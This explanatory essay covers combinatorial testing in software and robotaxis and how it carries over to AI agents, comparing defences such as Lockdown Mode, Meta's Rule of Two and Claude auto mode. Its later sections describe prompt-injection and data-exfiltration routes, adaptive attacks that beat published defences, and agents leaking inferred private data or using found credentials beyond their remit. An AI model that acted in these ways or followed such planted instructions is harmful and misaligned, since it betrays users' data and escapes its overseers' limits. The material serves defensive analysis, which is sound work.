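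Neither version stays the same for long. ChatGPT's sandbox gained new abilities without an announcement and later seemed to lose one. Even an unchanged sandbox offers less protection as models improve. The firewall around Code Interpreter in 2023 had to contain a model that wrote short Python programs, while the environment that OpenAI's models escaped in 2026 had to contain models that could find unknown software flaws. A company that replaces the model should therefore test the sandbox again, even if the network settings haven't changed.

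## How combinations are tested in software, driving and AI

A product with ten features that can each be on or off has 1,024 possible configurations, because every added feature doubles the number. Few companies could test them all, but testing each feature by itself doesn't show how the features behave together. Software engineers compromise by testing a small set of configurations in which every pair of features appears in all four settings: both on, both off, and each on without the other. Six tests are enough to cover every pair among ten features.

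### How a few tests cover every pair

The method works because each test covers many pairs at once. Ten features form 45 pairs, each with four possible settings, so there are 180 settings to cover. Each test sets all ten features, so it covers one setting of every pair, or 45 of the 180.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with three switches and four tests. The table applies this example to three driving conditions.

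| Test | Light | Weather | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | City street |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Freeway |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Freeway |
| 4 | Night | Rain | City street |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. The light and weather columns, for instance, include a dry day, a rainy day, a dry night and a rainy night. Mathematicians call a table with this property a covering array. This table requires four tests instead of eight, but it leaves out half of the combinations. One of those is a freeway in the rain at night, so the tests would miss a fault that occurs only under those three conditions together.

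*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes a construction that shows why six tests are enough for ten features. The first test has every feature off. Each feature is then on in exactly three of the other five tests, and no two features have the same three. Any two groups of three tests out of five overlap, so every pair of features is on together at least once. Because the groups differ, each feature in a pair is also on at least once while the other is off. There are only ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so an eleventh feature would require a seventh test.

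Covering every group of three features takes more tests. For ten features, the NIST guide uses 13 tests, and Lawrence and colleagues give 12 as the minimum. The savings grow with the size of the system. A system with 34 on-off factors has about 17 billion configurations, but 33 tests cover every group of three. For ten factors with four values each, 151 planned tests cover every group of three, while random selection needs more than 900.

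A covering array can reveal a fault without identifying its cause. If the car fails test 4, the engineer has to run more tests to find out whether night, rain or the two together caused the failure. The array also includes most pairs only once or a few times. That is enough for a program that fails every time it receives the same input, but a car that crashes on one rainy night in 100,000 will almost certainly pass. The formula used for road conditions calculates an interaction from rates, which take many repetitions to measure.

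### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

Testing pairs is worthwhile only if one or two factors are enough to trigger most failures. A microwave oven that fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes has a two-factor fault, and testing all pairs of settings would find it. In 1999, NIST began investigating how many factors it takes to cause real failures. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data and compared them with failures in other software. The 2010 guide added two more systems.

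| System | One factor | Up to two | Up to three | Most factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 4 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |
| NASA data system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 4 |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 5 |

These figures suggest that testing steps one at a time could miss many failures. In the five systems with complete data, single factors account for 17% to 68% of failures, so testing each factor separately could miss 32% to 83%. Another 25% to 47% of failures require exactly two factors. Testing all pairs would find most failures in these five systems, but it would still miss 38% of those in network security.

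Some types of failure involve fewer factors than others. Of 3,045 software flaws that let an attacker knock a service offline, 93% needed only one factor. NIST therefore recommends choosing the depth of testing to suit the system, and covering groups of four to six factors where failures would be serious. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, updated in 2025, researchers have not found a failure that needs more than six factors.

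The evidence has gaps. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the factors, and researchers planted the errors in the aircraft system. Some browser and server reports didn't make clear which conditions mattered. Kuhn and colleagues counted the doubtful conditions, so the highest numbers may be too high. The counts also seem likely to miss some complex failures, because a failure that needs six unusual conditions may never occur during testing, or may occur once and be impossible for engineers to reproduce.

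Testers also have to divide continuous quantities such as rainfall into a few bands, and a poor division can hide a fault. A single "heavy rain" band, for example, would group a storm that drains away with one that floods an underpass. Someone must also know the correct result of every test, which is harder for a driving decision than for a sum.

Kuhn and colleagues warned that covering arrays may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. This is the most important limit for cars and AI agents. They cited a study of a program that planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Testing all pairs of inputs found more than 80% of the bugs that affected whether the planner reached a correct plan, but only about half of those in its engine and interfaces.

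### Handling or excluding each combination on the road

In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), Koopman and Fratrik describe the many factors that an automated car's developer has to consider. They group these under four headings: the operational design domain, which includes road type and weather; the objects and events the car must respond to; the manoeuvres it makes; and the faults it may develop, such as a dirty sensor or an outdated map.

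For every combination across the four headings, the developer has to either show that the car handles it safely or exclude it from the conditions in which the car may operate. Ten entries under each heading would produce 10,000 combinations. Covering every pair of entries from different headings would take at least 100 tests, since any two headings have 100 pairs between them and each test can include only one of those.

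Cruise's 2023 crash shows why the list of factors to test in combination has to include more than driving conditions. The crash combined a pedestrian landing in the car's lane, a dangerous pullover and a map error. A test plan covering only hours, speed, area and weather would have included none of them.

Koopman and Fratrik argue that developers may leave out a combination only if they have rigorous evidence that it is improbable, because unlikely things happen often to some vehicle in a large fleet. At Waymo's half a million trips a week, a combination that occurs on one trip in a million would turn up about 26 times a year.

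A permit can exclude combinations of conditions only if it has conditional limits. Waymo's California domain has no such limits, so by Koopman and Fratrik's standard, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle nearly every combination of the conditions it lists.

Their paper lists construction zones and floods, so both were known hazards years before they caused Waymo's recalls. But it warns that some combinations of factors may have dangerous "emergent effects" even after a developer has dealt with each factor individually. Waymo's entries into freeway construction zones fit that description. The paper does not explain how to find such effects among so many combinations, but calls this an essential next step.

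Testers can use simulation to test dangerous combinations, but a simulator may not produce the conditions they request. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators that use AI to generate traffic scenes in response to the car's driving. It notes that a request for a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with only vehicles. In its main experiment, 304 of 360 attempts fully produced the requested conditions and 56 produced them only partly.

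A covering array is sensitive to such errors because it repeats few combinations. If each test independently has an 84% chance of producing the right conditions, all four tests in the table above would do so only about half the time. Losing one test would leave three pairs untested. Testers therefore need to check what the simulator produced before they count a combination as covered.

### What ordinary driving tests unplanned

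Night and rain often occur together, so a robotaxi fleet that operates in both will encounter rainy nights at their natural frequency, which gives the company evidence without a test plan. Suppose that 30% of trips take place at night, 10% in rain and 20% on freeways, and that one trip in 1,000 encounters a closed lane or ramp. The table uses these invented shares, assumed to be independent, to compare a fleet of Waymo's size with an early stage of a release.

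| Combination | At 500,000 trips a week | At 1,000 trips a week |
|---|---|---|
| Night and rain | 15,000 a week | 30 a week |
| Freeway and rain | 10,000 a week | 20 a week |
| Freeway and closure | 100 a week | One every 5 weeks |
| Freeway, closure and rain | 10 a week | One every 50 weeks |
| Freeway, closure, rain and night | 3 a week | One every 3 years |

Even the small fleet regularly drives on rainy nights, so a serious weakness there would probably show up early. But it would rarely encounter a freeway closure, and might never encounter one on a rainy night. Staged release works least well for unusual combinations like this, because the early stages are kept small to limit harm and therefore include few of them. The company then encounters many of them for the first time after it has expanded.

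Real conditions are not independent. Road crews often close freeway lanes at night, when traffic is light, so closures and darkness coincide more often than is assumed in the table. Company policy also affects which combinations a fleet encounters, since pausing service for storms keeps floods out of the fleet's record.

Testing conditions at their natural frequency also gives a more realistic measure of accuracy. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of software that distinguishes cats from dogs, recognising 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% in a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% with the numbers reversed. With the mix of cats and dogs found in Germany, it is 90.7%. Wiesbrock concludes that tests of AI systems must include conditions in proportion to how often they occur, and criticises combinatorial testing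 for ignoring these frequencies.

The criticism applies when a company wants to know how often its system will fail. It is less persuasive when the company wants to find faults, because a representative sample contains very few of the rare cases where faults may remain. A robotaxi company needs ordinary mileage to estimate its crash rate, but to look for faults it also needs tests that overrepresent rare situations such as freeway closures.

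A company could also use its mileage to decide which tests to run. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, shows how to calculate how many combinations any set of tests covers, even one that wasn't designed to cover combinations. The company could count the trips in its logs that included each pair of conditions, then stage the missing pairs on a closed course. Publishing the counts would give a regulator much more information than total mileage does.

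Crash studies that examine conditions one at a time cannot fill these gaps. *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles in similar circumstances. Automated vehicles generally did better, but their odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high as human drivers' at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning.

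Multiplying these figures would give odds ten times as high when an automated car turns at dusk, but this is valid only if turning and low light do not affect each other, which a study of interaction would have to establish. The true figure could be much lower or higher. To estimate it, researchers would need data on all four combinations of the two conditions, as they would for light and weather.

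So road conditions interact more often than is commonly assumed. For example, a wet road adds more to braking distance at high speed than at low speed, and Waymo had serious trouble with freeway construction zones and flooded roads in 2026. It is better supported to say that a large fleet gets plenty of practice with common pairs of conditions. This makes it reasonable to add night driving to a service that already operates in rain, if the company watches the results. It gives little reassurance about rare pairs, or about driving at higher speeds in situations the cars have met only on slow streets.

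### Tool calls that are harmless one at a time

An AI agent can cause harm through a sequence of individually harmless actions, even if nobody intends it. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that prepares an expense report. It reads a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the same lunch, a contact card for a recruiter at a rival company and a search about non-compete agreements. Together these suggest that the user is looking for a new job, though none reveals much alone, and the assistant includes this in a report to the user's manager.

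The researchers built 1,000 artificial cases of this kind. Each gave the model six tools and a task that required information from two to five of them. The researchers checked that the results together supported the sensitive conclusion and that no single result did. Across six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agents completed 98.0% of the tasks and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%.

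The models ran with reasoning switched off in that test. With it on, four of them still leaked in an average of 81.4% of cases. Instructions in the prompt to protect privacy helped only slightly. Every case contained a secret for the model to infer, so these rates are not estimates of how often leaks happen in ordinary use. But they show that checking each tool separately would have missed the problem. Withholding a tool wouldn't have been a good solution, since the agent needed all the relevant ones for its task.

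*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports a similar contrast for skills, add-ons that give an agent instructions and sometimes programs. Attacks almost never succeeded through individual skills, but more than 33% succeeded when the agent used skills in combination. By the interaction formula, nearly all of that risk comes from the combination. In a separate test in the same paper, confusion over who had authorised an action had a smaller effect, raising the share of risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%.

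In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how common dangerous pairs are among add-ons that people can install. They downloaded 1,520 skills from a public registry and listed what each could do, such as read files or send data over a network. They then defined ten forbidden combinations of abilities. On their own, 651 of the skills had none of these combinations, and they formed 211,575 pairs.

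Their software flagged 22.25% of the pairs because the two skills together had a forbidden combination. After people reviewed a sample of 200, the researchers estimated that about 18% of the flags pointed to a real risk. On a further assumption about how the flags overlap, that amounts to roughly 4% of all pairs, or about 8,600 risky pairs in one registry, all of which would pass a check of individual skills.

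A dangerous pair doesn't necessarily lead to harm, because the model may refuse to use it. When the researchers installed selected pairs and made an openly harmful request, Claude Haiku 4.5 began the harmful sequence in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the first step, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment that kept the request unchanged, compliance was highest when no skills were installed, at 17 of 18 trials. The skills in that experiment determined what the agent could reach, but they didn't make it more likely to comply.

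### Why a covering array misses most AI combinations

In theory, AI features suit a covering array better than road conditions do, because a company can switch features on and off but can't control the weather. By the rule that Lawrence and colleagues give, 12 configurations would cover all 24,753 pairs of ChatGPT Work's 223 tools.

But a tool that is switched on may never run. Each configuration after the first would have roughly 120 tools available, and an agent asked to book a restaurant might call three of them. The array would cover pairs of switches, but the harm in Qiao and colleagues' cases came from what the agent did with the results of several calls. Testers would have to write tasks that make the agent use each pair of tools, and the order of the calls may matter too. Ten tools and five calls allow 100,000 sequences. Kuhn and colleagues describe a version of the covering array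 for the order of events, which could considerably reduce the number of sequences to test.

A table can list whether a road is wet or dry, but it cannot list every email an AI model might receive, because an email can contain anything. Small changes in wording can change what the model does. If testers sort messages into categories such as invoices, invitations and complaints, two invoices may still lead to different actions. These categories also have no natural order or limit, unlike the bands for rainfall.

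In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much existing safety tests for agents leave out. They used a language model to list plausible sequences of tool calls, and then to write situations in which an ordinary user might trigger them. In one type of failure, which can happen without anyone being malicious, an agent transfers money to an account number that has gone out of date since an earlier step.

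The researchers then turned three existing sets of safety tests into rules, such as things the agent must check before acting, and gave the rules to the agent. If those tests had been complete, the rules should also have prevented unsafe behaviour in the new scenarios, but more than 20% of the new cases remained unsafe. The main experiments used small, older models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and another model judged what was unsafe, so the rate may be quite different for current agents. The share of uncovered cases kept growing as the researchers generated more scenarios, which is more telling than the rate itself. They describe the space of unsafe interactions as unbounded and do not claim to have covered it.

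Ordinary use does test AI combinations to some extent. Many people ask an assistant with memory to search the web, so a fault that common requests trigger should appear quickly, much as a weakness on rainy nights would in a robotaxi fleet. But users decide which accounts to connect, which files to upload and what to ask for, and later customers can make very different choices from the volunteers in a pilot, whereas the weather doesn't change because more people have joined a robotaxi service. Attackers also create combinations that ordinary users would never produce.

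An AI company could still measure coverage by counting how often its agents call each pair of tools within the same task, then direct testers to pairs with few records. But a million tasks that combined browsing with email would be good evidence of how the agent handles the web pages and messages that users happened to bring, and much weaker evidence of how it handles a page written to deceive it.

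## Limiting data flows and actions instead of features

If a company can't test every combination of features, it can restrict what any combination is able to do. It might close the routes by which data leaves, limit the actions an agent takes without a person's approval, or define the tasks and users the product is for.

### OpenAI's labels and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) announced two measures against prompt injection. The "Elevated Risk" label marks a few existing features in ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's web browser, Atlas. In Codex, it appears on the settings screen where a developer can give the agent network access, with an explanation of what changes, the risks and when such access is appropriate. OpenAI will remove a label once it decides that better safeguards have made the feature safe enough for general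 use.

Removing a label could therefore mark the end of a stage in a release, but OpenAI gives no threshold for doing so. A label also doesn't block anything, and because it applies to one feature, it can't easily warn about a combination. Network access is far more dangerous for an agent that can read customer records than for one working on public code, but the feature carries the same label in both cases.

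Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that blocks ways data can leave ChatGPT, regardless of which feature provides them. The table is based on OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

| Part of ChatGPT | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | No web images, and ordinary replies may not display images; uploads and image generation still work |
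| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | No network access for the code it generates |
| Files | No downloads for analysis; manual uploads still work |
| Apps on personal accounts | No live access or write actions that conflict with the protections |
| Memory | No change |
| Network access in Codex | No change |

A cached page is a copy that OpenAI has already stored. Reading it sends no request to the original website, so an attacker who runs that site receives nothing. Displaying an image from the web does send a request, so it can leak data. Willison describes such a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, where images in a message could send data out when the user opened it.

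Lockdown Mode acts only on the last stage of a data theft. A cached page or an uploaded file can still contain hostile instructions, and ChatGPT may follow them and give a wrong answer. In the formula for thefts through memory and browsing, H × f × D × E, the setting lowers only E, the chance that the data can get out. OpenAI can therefore leave memory on, which preserves much of the assistant's usefulness.

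OpenAI warns that, even with Lockdown Mode on, some risk of data escaping may remain through apps, new techniques or "unforeseen combinations of capabilities". Brinsa (2026), in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, reports that data escaped through a feature that Lockdown Mode's list did not cover. Users can also switch the setting off for a single chat. If ChatGPT had saved a hostile instruction to memory while the setting was on, it might read that instruction in the later chat, when data can leave by the blocked routes again.

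OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode only to organisations on its enterprise, education and healthcare plans. On June 4, it began extending the mode to personal accounts and small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*, this includes free accounts. In larger workplaces, the setting does not automatically disable every app. Administrators have to decide which apps and actions to allow, so two people with Lockdown Mode on may have quite different protection.

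OpenAI says most users don't need the mode. Willison liked that it relies on fixed rules rather than an AI model that an attacker could fool. But he thought its existence implied that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

Closing a route completely is also safer than allowing a list of approved destinations. Willison collected two examples of such lists failing. Claude Cowork could send data only to listed sites, but one of them was Anthropic's own service. The security firm PromptArmor found a way to send a user's files through that service to an attacker's account. The default list in Google's programming tool Antigravity included a site where anyone can collect incoming data.

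### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers actions as well as data flows. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

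An agent that needs all three properties should have a person approve its actions or use "another reliable means of validation". The rule builds on the lethal trifecta, but property C also covers actions other than sending data out, such as deleting files or placing an order.

The table applies the rule to two ways of using ChatGPT.

| Property | Lockdown Mode on a personal account, with memory | ChatGPT Work answering email on a schedule |
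|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy inputs | Yes, cached pages and uploaded files | Yes, messages from strangers |
| B: private data or sensitive systems | Yes, memory | Yes, the mailbox |
| C: outside changes or communication | Mostly blocked | Yes, sending replies |
| Under the rule | Can run unsupervised | Needs supervision |

Meta's example of an email agent suggests three ways to bring the second product within the rule. The agent could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment without a real mailbox, which removes B but also most of the agent's usefulness. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which limits C. The third option is probably the least restrictive for someone who wants help with an inbox, but a scheduled task that needs approval can't finish while the user is asleep.

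An agent may also change configuration during a session. Meta describes one that starts with A and C, researching on the open web without access to private data. It then loses the ability to communicate (C) before it gains access to internal systems (B). The switch has to be one-way because the agent may already have read a hostile page. An ODD can include similar conditional limits, but this one depends on what the agent has already done.

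Deciding whether an agent has a property can be hard. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests restricting C by letting the agent visit only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it constructed itself. Claude had a similar rule, but Paul got personal details out of Claude's memory anyway.

Meta says the rule is not sufficient against other problems, such as an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning. The rule also fits poorly with background work, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Anthropic's 2026 security tests illustrate the first limit. Claude Mythos 5 used login details it had found to enter a company's database, although nobody had hijacked it, so an agent that starts without B can acquire it.

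Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice available but objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can act only in non-sensitive ones, such as a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's answer is consistent, but it makes the rule depend heavily on someone correctly judging which systems are sensitive.

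### An ODD for an AI system

Lockdown Mode and the Rule of Two don't specify what the product is for. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed specifying this with an operational design domain, a concept borrowed from driving. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risk in the abstract. Aviation authorities likewise approve a particular design against particular requirements, rather than certifying a generic vehicle for all purposes.

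Khlaaf's ODD has five categories: the application, the people involved, the "vector" (the parts and interfaces through which harm can arise), protected characteristics such as age or disability, and assets such as data and money. For each intended use, the developer or user then assesses how likely and severe each hazard is within that domain.

Suppose a clinic uses a model to draft letters to patients. The application is health, the people include secretaries and patients, and the assets include medical records. A letter in poor Spanish could cause a patient to take the wrong dose, so the assessment should cover language. If the clinic then uses the same model to write advertisements, it needs a new assessment, even though it hasn't switched on any new feature.

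A feature-by-feature release would miss that change. But the clinic's limit is much harder to enforce than a robotaxi's map, because users can type anything into a general assistant. A separate product for patient letters, with a fixed form and no open chat box, would be easier to keep within its domain. The categories are also broad. One of Khlaaf's 17 sample applications is "Productivity and Education", which would cover much of what people do with ChatGPT.

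*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's setting from its powers. It defines the ODD as the set of world states in which the agent is certified to act. These states cover physical surroundings, what the agent can perceive, time and occupancy, authorisation, and social rules such as privacy. Within the ODD, an "autonomy envelope" sets how independently the agent may act, which actions and tools it may use, and how long it may continue before a check.

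In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. A corridor is poorly lit but still within the operational design domain (ODD), so the robot may use it below a set speed. If conditions fall outside the ODD, the system restricts the plan, hands over to a person, or falls back to a minimal risk condition.

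The proposal has three checks, each run when the information it needs becomes available. The first compares the plan with the instructions and policies, the second compares the ODD with the current surroundings, and the third monitors the action as it happens. If each check fails in at most 1% of cases, at least one fails in at most 3% of cases, even if the failures are related. The position paper proposes this design without testing it, and does not explain how to estimate those percentages when conditions drift.

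Any ODD depends on people knowing which variations matter. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) describes an operating domain as based on "human understanding of variations and expected limitations". Engineers share long experience of roads and weather, but have much less experience of what strangers might write in an email to an AI agent.

### Whether a feature is more like weather or a manoeuvre

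Bensalem and colleagues' separation suggests that comparing features to driving conditions is slightly wrong. Rain is part of a car's surroundings, while code execution is something an assistant can do, so it would be closer to a manoeuvre, such as reversing or changing lanes.

The standard ODD definition, as quoted by Wiesbrock, supports this reading. It refers to the conditions in which a driving system "or feature thereof" should function, so a feature has its own ODD and can't simply be part of one. Stettinger, in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems*, also brings two separate ideas from driving to AI: the ODD and "behavior competency", which concerns what the system must be able to do.

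The distinction is useful, but most AI features fall on both sides of it.

| Feature | New things the model meets | New things it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Accents, noise, other people talking | Speak |
| Memory | Details from earlier conversations | Save details for later ones |
| Browsing | Pages that anyone can publish | Send requests to websites |
| Computer use | Whatever is on the screen | Click and type in open programs |
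| Code execution without a network | Output from its own programs | Run programs on the files it has |

Browsing is the clearest mixture of a condition and a manoeuvre. It exposes the model to hostile pages, much as a freeway exposes a car to coned-off lanes, and it also lets the model contact websites. Code execution without a network is closest to a pure manoeuvre because nearly everything new the model encounters results from its own actions.

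A new driving condition can also require a new action, since a car can't use a freeway without merging at speed. So the distinction is more useful for dividing a step than for sorting steps into two kinds. A company could release browsing as two permissions, one covering the pages the model may read and the other covering the requests it may send. Lockdown Mode does roughly this by allowing stored pages and blocking live requests.

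OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the company has authorised. Cruise's permit had the same gap. It specified where and when the cars could drive, but the rule that would have prevented the dragging concerned an action, moving again after a collision.

### The case for relying on better models

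All these limits have drawbacks, and they may become less necessary if models learn to ignore hostile instructions. The best evidence for this view is Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026). In auto mode, a classifier checks each action in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Other checks scan incoming content for hostile instructions.

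Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test the system. The company wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft or financial fraud. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
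| The latest Claude models, without auto mode (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

In the second row, the Claude models resisted almost every attack without the extra safeguards. If that average covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, only two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection it adds.

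The tests were limited in other ways. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex as they stood on July 17, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the results don't cover the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. The attackers had also tuned their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the table.

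That last choice probably favoured the newer models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), as summarised by Willison, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. They defeated most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. Fixed attacks succeeded 0% of the time against one defence, but an automated attacker that could keep trying succeeded 99% of the time. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar weakness when Gray Swan trained its attacker for longer.

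Besides wanting independent confirmation, Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would prevent theft if a third-party software package's instructions told the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing the code. Later that month, Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that, by Rehberger's account, got past auto mode 80% of the time. The attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never mistook planted text for an instruction, so it doesn't contradict the zero in the table. But it shows that a result for one kind of attack doesn't establish the safety of the whole product. Willison concluded that agents still need a sandbox and restricted network access.

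There is stronger evidence that auto mode is better than asking people. In another experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding task in which one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with real projects. Even so, such a low refusal rate is a serious problem for any rule that relies on human approval, including the Rule of Two.

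Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so some of the difference may reflect the kinds of work they were doing. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, which extends it beyond the programming tool that these tests covered.

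### Comparing the options

| Option | Enforcement | Usefulness lost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated Risk label | None; the user decides | Almost none | No published measure of its effect on users |
| Lockdown Mode | Fixed rules in software | Live browsing, agents and many app actions | Clear reasoning, but no published success rate |
| Rule of Two | Software where a property is absent, otherwise approval | One of three abilities, or time spent approving | Worked examples; weak results for human approval |
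| ODD by task, user and setting | Easy in a narrow product, hard in open chat | Uses outside the stated purpose | Long use in driving, little testing in AI |
| Auto mode | A classifier's judgement | Few interruptions; occasional wrong blocks | Several large tests, mostly in Claude Code |

Auto mode has the most measurements, but Lockdown Mode has more dependable enforcement. Test results cover only the attacks someone tried, and they can become outdated when attackers adapt. A route that Lockdown Mode closes stays closed whatever an attacker writes, though someone may find a route the company overlooked.

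The reductions from the two approaches also multiply if the two defences fail independently. In the earlier invented example, memory and browsing together led to 5 thefts per million conversations, and a narrower rule on how data could leave cut that to 0.1. A better model that followed 0.1% of hostile instructions instead of 5% would also cut the rate to 0.1. Using both would cut it to 0.002. The true benefit would probably be smaller, because an attacker with time to study both defences may find a way around them together.

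Lockdown Mode is too restrictive for most people to leave on all the time. Someone planning a holiday, for example, needs current prices and may want the assistant to make the booking. But a user asking about a medical report loses little by going without live websites for one conversation. OpenAI already lets users switch the mode off for a single chat, but it would be safer to switch it on automatically when a chat involves sensitive data.

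A company could also stage a release by launching an agent with every outside route closed and opening the routes one at a time. The agent could first read stored pages, then read live pages on named sites, then write drafts for a person to send, and finally send messages itself. Each step would be defined more exactly than "browsing" or "agent mode", and the company could close one route again without withdrawing the whole feature. Before customers get a new route, testers acting as attackers should try it together with everything already open, including memory.
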